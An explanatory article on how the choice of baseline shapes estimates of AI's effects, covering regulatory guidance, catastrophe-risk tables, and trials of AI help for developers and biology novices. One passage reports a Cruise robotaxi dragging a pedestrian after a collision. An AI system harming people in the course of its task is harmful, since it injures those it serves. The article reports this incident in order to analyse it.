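# Choosing the comparison when judging the effects of AI development

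## What a baseline is and why every effect needs one

An effect of artificial intelligence (AI) is the outcome of an actual or proposed course of events minus the outcome of a baseline. The baseline is the course of events used for comparison, usually what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians, economists and regulators use baselines whenever they estimate what a drug, a tax or a law does. The same reasoning applies to AI development, whether the outcome is the length of a queue at a call centre or the chance that humanity keeps control of its future. An estimate of what would have happened had something been different is called a counterfactual, and every claim about an effect contains one, even if it is unstated.

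In July 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer service roles and give the work to an AI voice bot. Its staff union soon reported that calls were increasing, and in August the bank backed down and admitted it still needed the roles. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models forecast the results of changes inside organisations, opens with this case and notes that nobody observed how long callers would have waited under the old roster. That missing number matters because the bot may have driven the calls up, or they may have risen that month anyway and the old staff would have struggled too.

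### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the standard way of writing this down, and credits its first use for questions of cause and effect to Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. Take a unit $u$, which might be a person, a firm or a country, and two things that could happen to it, a treatment $t$ and a control $c$. The unit has two potential outcomes, $Y_t(u)$ and $Y_c(u)$. The effect of $t$ relative to $c$ is

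$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

The definition includes "relative to $c$" because, as Holland argues, a cause has an effect only in comparison with another cause, even if that other cause is just the absence of the first. He then names the "fundamental problem of causal inference", which is that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. For example, a ten-year-old who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one.

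*Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences* (Imbens and Rubin, 2015) gives the example of a person who takes an aspirin for a headache and finds an hour later that the headache is gone. Whether the aspirin cured it depends on what would have happened without the tablet, which nobody observed. The aspirin cured the headache if it would otherwise have persisted, but had no effect if it would have ended by then anyway.

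Holland describes two ways round the problem. An experimenter may assume that things stay the same over time, so that yesterday's reading from a piece of equipment can stand in for the reading it would have given today. Or a statistician may expose some units to $t$ and others to $c$, and estimate the average difference across the population instead of the effect on a single unit. Both ways rely on assumptions that the data alone cannot confirm. For AI, the second way works on a modest scale. For example, a bank could put the bot in half its call centres. It fails for the largest questions, because there is no second world to compare with ours.

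What remains for those questions is some kind of model, and modellers do take the pairing seriously. *Economic World Model* (2026), a paper on simulated economies, runs each policy experiment twice, with the same starting state, the same behavioural rules and the same random numbers, and changes only the policy. It then reports the percentage gap between the two paths,

$$D = 100 \times \frac{X_{\text{policy}} - X_{\text{baseline}}}{X_{\text{baseline}}},$$

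where $X_{\text{policy}}$ is the simulated value at some date with the policy and $X_{\text{baseline}}$ the value at the same date on the matched baseline. If employment stands at 98 on one path and 100 on the other, the effect is minus 2 percent. Inside the computer the comparison is perfect. Outside it, as the paper grants, counterfactual responses "have no observed ground truth", and a model that reproduces the past well can still be wrong about the path nobody took. *RehearsalBench* has the same weak spot. Its simulator of bank contact centres draws on real call records, but what an AI intervention does in it also depends on assumptions that the designers wrote in (and, to their credit, documented).

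### What a baseline is not

A before-and-after comparison can be evidence about an effect if we also assume that nothing else changed. The situation before the change is the easiest substitute for a baseline, since somebody has usually measured it, but Imbens and Rubin reject it as a definition. They treat the same person an hour later as a different unit, because other things change over time.

Comparing a new rule's results with today's conditions is a common enough mistake that regulators have written guidance against it. *Counterfactuals* (2020), from the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), tells government departments that "do nothing" means whatever would happen over the period without the new rule, which is different from the status quo. If a rule affects shipbuilding and shipbuilding is already shrinking, the shrinkage belongs in the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that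 there are 100 shipyards today, and that 80 would survive the decade without the rule and 75 with it. The rule causes the loss of 5 yards, but a comparison with today would attribute 25 losses to it. The Mercatus Center, a research centre in the United States, also advises that baselines for American regulation have to include likely trends.

A baseline can be static, meaning that the world stays as it is at a chosen date, or dynamic, meaning that it includes the changes expected to happen anyway. Static baselines can be easier to use. When Britain was leaving the European Union, official guidance told departments to compare new laws with EU law as it would stand on exit, and the RPC remarks that this was much easier than forecasting what would happen without the new law. But using a static baseline means assuming that nothing else would have changed, which is rarely believable for AI over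 any period longer than a few months.

Another stand-in for a baseline is the best achievable outcome. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, scores an agent by how far it falls short of the best possible agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that this measure does not distinguish harm from imperfection. An agent may fall well short of the best and still leave everyone better off than they would have been without it. The paper proposes a different zero point, the *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$, which is the value, by the designer's own preferences, of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below this baseline is harm, and performance above it is a benefit even if it is disappointing.

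Harm comes in degrees, though, and a robot that knocks over a vase has also pushed the world below baseline value. So Marklund and colleagues add a lower reference point, *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. They illustrate it with the building game Minecraft. A human player has spent a long time putting up a city, and orthogonal value is roughly what is left if every block in the world becomes random, or turns to air. (The worst case would be lower still, a world full of things the player detests, but that takes an agent that is hostile rather than indifferent.) Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

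$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

The agent has undone the whole difference between the baseline and a world unaffected by human wishes if $\eta = 1$, and a tenth of that difference if $\eta = 0.1$.

The paper's worked example also shows how much the choice between a static and a dynamic baseline can matter. The world is a grid of 48 by 48 cells, with high rewards near one cell and low rewards near another. People have already moved the world close to the high-reward cell, and they keep nudging it closer. Orthogonal value is zero. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 is what the world would yield if it stayed frozen in its present state and about 3.7 is the improvement people would make without an agent. If someone deployed an agent and the total came out at 6, a case the paper does not consider, the agent would have added 1.9 relative to the frozen world but destroyed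 1.8 relative to the world as it would have developed. That loss is a little under a quarter of the distance from baseline value down to orthogonal value. Comparing the agent with the best possible agent would not show whether it had helped or harmed, because the best agent would do better than both this agent and a world with no agent.

The definition seems right, but "nobody deploys the agent" doesn't specify what happens instead. In the paper's examples, a human carries on improving things. If a competitor would have deployed a similar agent a month later, that agent belongs in the baseline, and baseline value could be a good deal lower. The mathematics allows this, but somebody has to decide what the world without the agent contains.

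A subtler mistake is to treat an accounting share as an effect. Suppose a voice bot answers 40 percent of a bank's calls (an invented figure). Without the bot, staff would have answered many of those calls and some callers would have used the website, so the bot's effect is not 40 percent of calls answered. The share divides up what happened, whereas the effect compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Shares also add up to 100 percent by construction, and effects need not. If two AI systems would each find the same flaw in a hospital's software, removing either one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero given the other, even though removing both would leave the flaw in place. When a government introduces several measures together, the RPC asks for special care in spelling out the counterfactual, partly to avoid counting the same impact twice.

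### Four comparisons and four answers

Four baselines recur in arguments about AI development. The first is a world without AI. The second is a world where progress is slower and similar systems arrive later. The third has the same technology but different governance, meaning the laws and institutions that constrain its developers. In the fourth, a different company or state is in the lead.

The table applies them to a single outcome, catastrophe, which here means anything that kills most people or permanently ends human control of the future. Every figure is invented for illustration.

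| Course of events | Chance of catastrophe | Effect of the present course, against this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Present course | 10% | |
| No AI | 3% | +7 points |
| Slower progress | 7% | +3 points |
| Other governance | 6% | +4 points |
| Another developer leading | 13% | −3 points |

So the present course raises the chance of catastrophe by seven points, by three or by four, or lowers it by three, depending on the baseline. All four figures are correct. The +7 is the added risk of catastrophe that humanity would avoid by doing without the technology altogether (the remaining 3 percent would come from things like nuclear war). The +3 is the risk added by going at the present speed, and the +4 is the risk added by the present rules. The −3 applies to a much narrower decision, whether a leading developer should drop out when a more reckless one would take its place.

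It is a mistake to answer one row's question with another row's figure. A company makes this mistake if it answers "should anybody build this?" with its −3. A critic makes it by holding the full +7 against that company's decision to stay in the lead, since the company's departure would not produce a world without AI. The rows also can't be added together. A world with both slower progress and better rules would be a sixth world with its own probability, which can't be calculated from the table's +3 and +4. The rows can still be compared with each other, which would help a legislature that could pass only one reform. On these figures, new rules beat delay by one point.

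The number of possible comparisons grows quickly once several parties act. Imbens and Rubin show this with two people who both have headaches in the same room. Each may or may not take an aspirin, which makes four situations. If one person's complaining can keep the other's headache going, there are six pairs of situations to compare for each person. The same applies to two AI developers who can each hurry or wait, so the effect of one hurrying has no single value unless we specify what the other does.

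Official cost estimates have gone wrong because of the baseline they used. A British assessment of some EU air-safety rules first put the apparent net saving to business at £9 billion a year. It assumed that without the rules in Britain, every other EU country would still apply them, which would have largely grounded British aircraft. The Regulatory Policy Committee preferred a baseline in which the EU rules did not exist. In another case, the responsible agency reported that an international convention on ships' ballast water would cost nothing, because shipowners would have to comply anyway in order to trade. Against a baseline with no convention, the initial estimate was £7.4 million.

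Neither of the replacement baselines described what would have happened if Britain had not acted. The RPC calls such baselines "constructed" and accepts them where they best inform the decision. In a case about nuclear safeguards, the main baseline was the existing European regime, although the department said this was no longer available after Britain's exit. A world without AI can be a legitimate baseline in the same way. No single company or government could bring it about, which is a good reason not to judge a single company's choice against it, but we can still use it to ask whether the technology is worth its risks.

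### Marginal and total risk

The 10 percent in the table's top row is a total risk, the chance of catastrophe on the present course from all causes, so it needs no baseline. Marginal risk is the risk that a model or a decision adds to a stated baseline, and it changes whenever the baseline does. Regulators usually work with marginal risk. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2025) states that the costs of a new legal provision are by definition incremental, meaning additional to what people would bear under business as usual.

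Total risk and marginal risk are useful for different purposes. Someone deciding how much to spend on emergency preparations needs the total, because people face the whole risk and not just one company's contribution to it. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know what the release would change. The two quantities can differ greatly. If the table showed that another developer in the lead would also mean a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the present leader's marginal risk against that baseline would be zero, but the world would be exactly as dangerous as before. A safety framework (a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards) can therefore permit a release under a limit on marginal risk that it would forbid under a limit on total risk. A scenario that gives only a probability of disaster gives the total risk, and readers can't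 work out from that what any particular decision would change.

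## Writing the comparison down before estimating anything

Anyone turning a forecast into an estimate of an effect has to specify a baseline, and should do so before estimating anything. Someone who has already seen the estimates can try several baselines and keep the one that gives the result they prefer.

The specification has to state five things, usually in this order: the decision and who can make it; how the two courses of action differ, and from what date; what stays fixed and what may change in response; the outcome, the people counted and the time horizon; and how likely the baseline is. A paragraph is often enough.

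### The decision comes first

The main rule is that the baseline follows from the decision. The baseline is what would happen if the decision-maker took the other option, and different decision-makers have different options. Suppose a company has trained an AI model that is good at writing malicious software. A legislature can forbid every company in its territory to release such models, so it should compare the country with and without the ban. The company can only withhold its own model, so its rivals' models are present in both of the scenarios it compares. A researcher at the company can resign, but the company would probably hire someone else, and the model would come out a little later or a little worse. The ban might prevent a great deal of harm, the company's restraint might prevent some of it, and the resignation might prevent hardly any. These three answers don't contradict each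 other.

The reason for the rule is that an estimate meant to guide a choice should include only what the choice changes. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which British government departments must follow when appraising public spending, gives the example of a railway extension to a town with poor transport links. The extension needs a refurbished station, new track and signals. Officials choosing between signalling systems should leave out the benefits of the railway, because the town's need for it is already settled. They also should not credit the signals with a share of those benefits, because signals are worth nothing without track.

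This example also shows where the rule can go wrong. Someone choosing signals can safely ignore the case for the railway only because someone else has examined it. In AI development, there may be no such person. Each researcher can take the company as given, and each company can take the industry as given. They may all correctly find that their own effect is small, while their combined effect is large and nobody has estimated it. The remedy is to apply the rule again at every level where a person or group could decide. If five companies could sign an agreement, they have a joint decision, and its baseline is a world without the agreement.

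Decision-makers may also use the rule as an excuse to leave out consequences. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the US Supreme Court held in May 2025 that a federal agency reviewing one project may disregard the environmental effects of other projects that feed into it or follow from it at another time or place. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) then issued guidance that, as the program reports in *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026), also excuses agencies from analysing the effects of other projects outside their regulatory authority. If a mine would open only because an agency approved a railway, the mine's pollution differs between approving the railway and rejecting it, so it is an effect of the approval whether or not the agency has to study it. Excusing the agency may still be a sensible limit on paperwork.

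### What governments require

Official guidance mostly agrees that a policy should be compared with what would happen if the government did not act. HM Treasury calls this "business as usual" and says it "does not mean doing nothing", because people, companies and public bodies would go on pursuing their aims with the means they have. Officials must keep business as usual on the final shortlist even if it fails to meet the objectives, which would rule out any other option. They then separate *deadweight*, the outcomes that would have happened anyway, from *additionality*, the outcomes caused by the intervention. In the earlier shipyard example, the 20 closures that would have happened without the rule are deadweight and the other 5 are additional.

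HM Treasury also says officials should usually show the costs and benefits of every option in full, including business as usual, rather than set business as usual to zero and report only the differences from it. This is good advice for AI too, because readers can work out the marginal risk from the two totals but not the reverse.

American agencies work from *Circular No. A-4, Regulatory Analysis* (2003), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major federal rules. PolicyRisk, an explainer site, summarizes the required baseline as what would happen without the rule, given existing regulations and market trends. OMB issued a new version of the circular in November 2023, but in January 2025 the White House (2025) ordered OMB's director to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, confirms that the 2023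 revisions are gone, so the 2003 version is the one in force in late 2026. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), who was one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still argues for updating it.

European Union officials follow the European Commission's *Better regulation guidelines* (2021) and its toolbox, which the Commission last updated in December 2025. The toolbox counts only costs additional to business as usual, so the comparison is much the same as in the United Kingdom or the United States. The Commission wants officials to quantify significant impacts where they can, and to describe them in words as well.

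American environmental review uses the same comparison but calls it the "no-action alternative". A federal agency considering a project under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) studies what would happen if it did not approve the project. Lawyers in this field often keep the word "baseline" for existing physical conditions. According to Aviation & Airport Development Law's *The California Supreme Court Clarifies Environmental Review Baselines* (2010), project proponents often confuse the two. Existing conditions are a static baseline and the no-action alternative is a dynamic one, so the two can differ greatly for a motorway near a fast-growing town. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), completed in January, ended the council's government-wide NEPA rules, and agencies are writing their own. The Department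 of the Interior (2026), for example, now bases its procedures directly on the Act.

### What differs, and from what date

"Without AI" might mean without any machine learning, including spam filters and chess engines, or only without large language models. "A pause" might mean that a company stops training new models, or that it also stops using the ones it has. Imbens and Rubin rule out this kind of vagueness by assuming that a treatment has no hidden versions that would lead to different outcomes. In AI policy, the versions are rarely equivalent, so analysts have to specify which one they mean.

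The written comparison should also say how the difference comes about. AI development could slow down because of a treaty, a shortage of chips or a war over Taiwan, and the war would change a great deal besides the pace of AI. The usual choice is the smallest departure the decision-maker could bring about, with everything before it left as it was, because this keeps the comparison close to things we can observe. A larger departure makes sense for a larger question, such as whether humanity should want the technology at all, but the estimate will then depend more on imagination.

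Analysts could start the comparison when a decision is announced or when it takes effect. The announcement is usually the better choice because some people react before the decision takes effect. The later date is easier to use, since it matches the formal change, but it misses those early reactions. If a legislature announces a rule in 2027 that applies from 2029, companies may rush out their models in 2028. An analyst who starts the comparison in 2029 would include that rush in both the scenario with the rule and the one without it, so the estimated effect would leave it out.

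Some comparisons have to begin in the past. *Baseline* (Joint Assessment Team, 2003), a presentation for American officials who assess damage from oil spills and chemical releases, defines the baseline as the condition a natural resource would be in today if the release had never happened. This may differ from its condition just before the release, since other things would have changed it in the meantime. In *American Rivers*, a case that Aviation & Airport Development Law also describes, the accepted baseline was the environment as it existed when the relicensing of a hydropower scheme was proposed. Conservation groups had wanted to compare the scheme with the river basin as it would have been if nobody had built the projects.

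The two cases use different baselines because the decisions are different. Officials assessing a spill have to set compensation for it, so their baseline must leave out the spill, even though nobody can undo it. A licensing authority decides about the coming years, and its baseline includes the past damage because that damage is there whatever it decides. (The conservation groups had a point, though, because if every renewal starts from the river as it is, no renewal ever accounts for the original damage.) By the same reasoning, a court judging an AI company's liability for a model would use a baseline from before the model's release, while the company deciding about its next model would include the earlier one in both of the outcomes it compares.

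The rule about decisions applies only when someone intends to act on the answer. A historian asking whether AI has been good for people so far may choose any baseline, as long as it is clearly stated.

### What stays fixed and what may respond

Most methods for estimating effects from data assume that one unit's treatment doesn't change another unit's outcome. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. If $d_i$ is what happens to unit $i$ and $d_{-i}$ is what happens to all the others, the assumption is

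$$Y_i(d_i, d_{-i}) = Y_i(d_i) \quad \text{for every } d_{-i}.$$

The assumption that treating one person or group doesn't affect the others is plausible for aspirin when the patients live in separate houses. It fails for vaccines, because a vaccinated neighbour is less likely to infect you. It could also fail in a trial of a voice bot in half of a bank's call centres. If callers who dislike the bot hang up and ring a centre with human staff, queues grow there too. Comparing the two halves then no longer gives the effect of the bot.

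AI development badly violates the assumption that one developer's conduct doesn't affect the others. Developers compete for the same customers, chips and engineers, and watch each other's releases. If one shortens its safety testing to launch early, the others have a reason to do the same. The influence can also be good, as when one company publishes a safeguard and others copy it. A catastrophe would harm the careful developer's customers along with everyone else. We therefore learn little about how recklessness affects the world by comparing how careful and reckless developers fare within it.

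Take two developers, A and B, who can each wait or hurry. The invented figures are the chance of catastrophe in each case.

| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4% | 7% |
| A hurries | 7% | 12% |

A adds 3 percentage points by hurrying if B will wait regardless, and 5 if B will hurry regardless. If B will copy whatever A does, A's choice is between 4 percent and 12 percent, so hurrying adds 8 points, 3 directly and 5 by causing B to hurry too. If each of $n$ developers has two options, each developer has two possible outcomes without interference and $2^n$ with it, which is 32 for five developers.

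The simplest option is to hold B fixed, which is right if B can't observe A's choice or can't react before the horizon. Letting B respond is right for A in most other cases, but it requires forecasting B's behaviour, which may be the least certain part of the estimate. Treating A and B as a single unit, and comparing both hurrying with both waiting, suits a regulator with power over both. This puts the interference inside the unit, but leaves no second industry to compare that unit with.

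The same question arises for everyone else who might react to the decision. The Regulatory Policy Committee has had to consider what businesses would have done voluntarily. If nine in ten factories would have fitted a guard to a dangerous machine anyway, a law requiring the guard changes what happens only in the remaining one. A workable rule is to hold fixed whatever the decision can't change within the period being studied, such as the number of chip factories over the next six months, and to let everything else change in response to the decision.

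### Which outcome, for whom and by when

Officials using *The Green Book* count benefits to residents of the United Kingdom, include effects outside the organisation making the proposal, and follow costs and benefits from the start of a project to its decommissioning. An analyst could make each of these choices differently. A national government may reasonably put its own residents first, but an AI catastrophe would also harm people in other countries, and a national count would leave out most of its victims. A short horizon makes forecasts more reliable, but it can hide a disaster that a policy only postpones. If a policy moves a catastrophe from 2035 to 2040 and the analysis ends in 2037, the policy will appear to have prevented it.

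*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) shows that the result of a comparison can depend heavily on whose outcomes count, even when everyone agrees on the baseline. Its first example is Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco. In September 2023, a study published by Cruise found that its taxis were at fault in 94 percent fewer accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged her for about 20 feet as it pulled over. A human driving the taxi would probably not have dragged her. California suspended Cruise's permission to operate, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis.

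Lehner and Yeo call such an event a *counterfactual miss*, a bad decision that would not have happened without the AI. A *counterfactual hit* is a good decision that would not have happened without it. In their example, a clinic uses AI to read scans for cancer. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. With the AI, the clinician finds 25 cancers that she would have missed alone, but misses 10 that she would have found. The AI also causes 70 false alarms and prevents 90 others. Overall, she finds 15 more cancers and raises 20 fewer false alarms with the AI than without it.

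The clinic's managers face something else as well. A missed cancer often leads to a review, and the review may conclude that the clinician would have found it without the AI, which invites a lawsuit. Hardly anyone reviews a correct diagnosis. Lehner and Yeo therefore add up two sums,

$$U = \sum p\,u + \sum p\,d\,c,$$

where $p$ is the probability of each combination of truth, decision with AI and decision without it, $u$ is the value of the outcome however the clinician reached it, $d$ is the chance that somebody discovers the AI made the difference, and $c$ is the further gain or loss to the clinic if they do. The second sum, with their illustrative values, looks like this:

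| The AI's effect on the decision | $p$ | $d$ | $c$ | $p\,d\,c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 0.025 | 1% | +5 | +0.00125 |
| Cancer missed | 0.010 | 80% | −30 | −0.24 |
| False alarm raised | 0.070 | 10% | −2 | −0.014 |
| False alarm avoided | 0.090 | 1% | +5 | +0.0045 |

The first sum is 0.18 without the AI and 0.40 with it, so the value of the diagnoses more than doubles. But the second sum is about −0.25, which leaves the clinic with 0.15, less than it had before. Its managers therefore have a reason to refuse a tool that would help their patients. A health ministry deciding for the whole country would care much less about who gets the blame, and ought to adopt it. The clinic and the ministry both use the same baseline, clinicians reading scans unaided.

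These numbers are made up, and Lehner and Yeo advise against filling in the table by asking experts to guess. Experts tend to be overconfident about how well they would have done alone, and hindsight makes a missed tumour look obvious. Measurement is also difficult because a clinician who has seen the AI's reading can't forget it. The readings with and without AI therefore have to come from different clinicians, which is Holland's fundamental problem again.

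In the simulations, which hold the AI's accuracy fixed, a change in how people use the tool can turn the clinic's gain into a loss. If clinicians automatically accept every confident reading, the clinic loses, and it loses most in the conditions that are best for patients. If they accept confident findings of cancer but ignore every all-clear from the AI, both patients and the clinic gain. Adding explanations of the AI's readings helps patients further, but the clinic can lose again because clinicians sometimes abandon a correct judgment after reading a persuasive explanation.

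Whether people discover an algorithm's mistakes also depends on whether they can reconstruct the baseline, meaning what would have happened without it. American courts use an algorithm called COMPAS to predict reoffending. Nobody can tell what a parole board would have decided without it, so the future offenders it misses go unnoticed. If a better algorithm replaced COMPAS, journalists could run COMPAS on the same prisoners and find future offenders whom it would have kept in prison but the new algorithm released. Lehner and Yeo suggest running both side by side, so that people find COMPAS's mistakes too.

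### How likely the baseline is

A baseline is a forecast, and it can be wrong. American transport agencies often assume in their no-action alternative that people will build new houses and shops. Nossaman's *California Court Complicates Environmental Baseline Determinations*, a law firm's note, reports that federal appeals courts disagree about how much evidence this assumption needs. Houses that people would build only if a road were there don't belong in a baseline without that road. Similarly, a rival's AI model doesn't belong in the baseline if the rival would build it only in response to the decision in question. A law is also evidence about what would happen, but sometimes rather weak evidence. Nossaman describes a California case in which the court upheld a baseline that left out emission cuts that a regulation already required of trucks and buses but that they had not yet achieved.

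A single best guess is the simplest baseline, and it is fine when the alternatives are unlikely or would give a similar answer. Otherwise, one can weight the possible baselines by their probabilities. In the example of the two developers, suppose B hurries with probability 20 percent if A waits and 60 percent if A hurries. The chance of catastrophe is then $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 7 = 4.6$ percent if A waits and $0.4 \times 7 + 0.6 \times 12 = 10$ percent if A hurries, so A's hurrying adds 5.4 percentage points. This average is useful for a single decision-maker who accepts the probabilities. If readers disagree about how likely B is to hurry, it is better to report each case separately so they can apply their own weights.

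HM Treasury also has officials calculate *switching values*, the values at which a key assumption would change the conclusion. In the cancer example, the clinic loses if reviewers trace 80 percent of the AI's missed cancers back to it, but gains if the figure is below about 71 percent. Nobody knows such a probability that precisely, so the example shows that a clinic could have good reason to refuse a helpful tool, but not how many clinics do.

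### Two versions of "AI will cost jobs"

The claim that AI will lead to job losses doesn't specify a decision, a date or a group of workers. The two versions below are precise, and all their figures are invented.

| | An insurer's decision | A legislature's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Install an AI system for settling claims, or don't | Let insurers settle claims without human review, or don't |
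| What differs | This insurer uses the system from January 2027 | Every insurer in the country may do so from January 2027 |
| Fixed | Rivals install their systems either way | Laws in other countries |
| May respond | Customers, who can switch insurers | Premiums, wages and hiring in all industries |
| Outcome | The insurer's claims handlers at the end of 2028 | Everyone in work in the country at the end of 2031 |
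| Likelihood of the baseline | High, since rivals have signed contracts | Moderate, since it needs a five-year forecast of the economy |
| On the baseline | 850 | 20.00 million |
| With the change | 700 | 20.01 million |
| Effect | −150 | +10,000 |

The insurer employs 1,000 claims handlers today and would employ 700 with the system. Without the system it would still shrink to 850, as customers left for cheaper rivals and it stopped replacing people who retired. The decision to use the system therefore removes 150 jobs, but a newspaper comparing 700 with 1,000 would report 300 lost jobs. For the legislature, which counts jobs across all industries, the number of people in work goes up, because cheaper insurance leaves households with more to spend elsewhere and other industries hire.

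"AI will cost jobs" is therefore true of the insurer's decision and false of the legislature's. The answer for the legislature also depends on whose jobs are counted. If the country had 44,000 claims handlers at the end of 2031 without the permission and 35,000 with it, their union could correctly say that the law eliminated 9,000 claims-handling jobs, while other industries gained 19,000. The national figure could also be negative at an earlier date, such as 2028, if many of those 9,000 people were still looking for work then.

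## Measuring present effects against a world without AI

Researchers can approximate a world without AI on a small scale by taking AI away from some people or some tasks. Where that isn't possible, they compare people who use AI more with people who use it less, or they work from national accounts. All of these methods use a substitute for the world without AI, and a bad enough substitute can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none.

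### Software developers with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years. Each listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. There were 246 jobs, which took about two hours each. The outcome was

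$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1,$$

so a negative value means that AI saves time.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Economists and machine learning experts expected cuts of 39 and 38 percent. Jobs actually took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI than when they couldn't, with a confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 2 to 39 percent longer. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

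Surveys are a poor way to find a baseline. These developers were experts on their own code and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

Becker and colleagues also had the developers define each job before the coin flip, so the work was the same whichever way the coin fell. Some earlier studies instead counted lines of code or the number of changes that developers submitted. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

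The baseline in this trial is narrower than "a world without AI" suggests. Developers in the AI condition could choose not to use AI, so the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use it. In the other condition, they could still use search engines, some of which run on AI. Everyone else, including other contributors to the same projects, kept their AI tools throughout. The 19 percent is the effect of letting an expert use early-2025 tools on one task while everything else stayed the same. Becker and colleagues warn against applying this result to other settings or later models.

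### When the control group walks out

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Unlike in the first trial, tasks took less time with AI in the raw results, which METR (2026) published in February. They took 18 percent less time among the returning developers (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less among the new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

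Their reluctance damaged the comparison in several ways. Some developers refused to take part, and they were probably the ones who expected most from AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

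One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, of which eight take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 with AI, and two take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 19.2 with AI, a saving of 66 percent. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the trial will find a saving of only 5 percent. Randomisation can't correct this, because it only applies to the tasks that developers submit.

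METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves these developers, although it notes that the problem seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. It believes AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this largely on conversations with them, and the first trial showed that such impressions can be far off. Developers who run several AI agents at once also find it hard to say how long any one task took.

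Higher pay and shorter trials would help with recruitment, and METR is considering both. It could also give developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from choosing easy ones. It could assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial, but that would probably drive away even more of the AI enthusiasts.

None of this would solve a problem with the baseline. By late 2025 many developers had organised their work around AI, and one compared doing things the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Taking AI away from such a developer is different from AI never having existed, because the developer would then have kept up other habits, and somebody might have built better tools of other kinds. A sudden loss of AI is the right baseline for estimating the effect of an outage. But it could exaggerate how much AI has benefited software,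 even while the missing developers and tasks make the benefit look too small. We don't know which error is larger.

### Novices in a laboratory

Trials work better where people don't yet depend on AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused to make a dangerous virus. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

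A control group of 76 people used the internet, with AI models blocked. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent).

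Nine successes are too few to show that AI had no effect. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or raised it from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent. The trial rules out a tenfold increase, but not a smaller one that would still concern someone responsible for biosecurity.

The parts of the sequence offer a little more evidence. Among participants with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21. In an analysis they hadn't planned, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably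 helped somewhat. It helped less with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents.

Only four members of the control group reported secretly using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. People's beliefs about AI were again a poor guide to its effects. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

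Because both groups had the internet, the trial shows what mid-2025 models added to it. This is marginal risk against a baseline with search engines and videos but no chatbots. That baseline is demanding, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. AI might have looked far more useful compared with a library, and less useful compared with a knowledgeable friend. We can't judge the comparison with a friend from this trial, because Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging and let participants read forums but not post in them.

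A company deciding whether to release a new model would instead need a post-AI baseline, in which novices can already use older models. The trial would have needed a third group with access to only the older models to provide that baseline.

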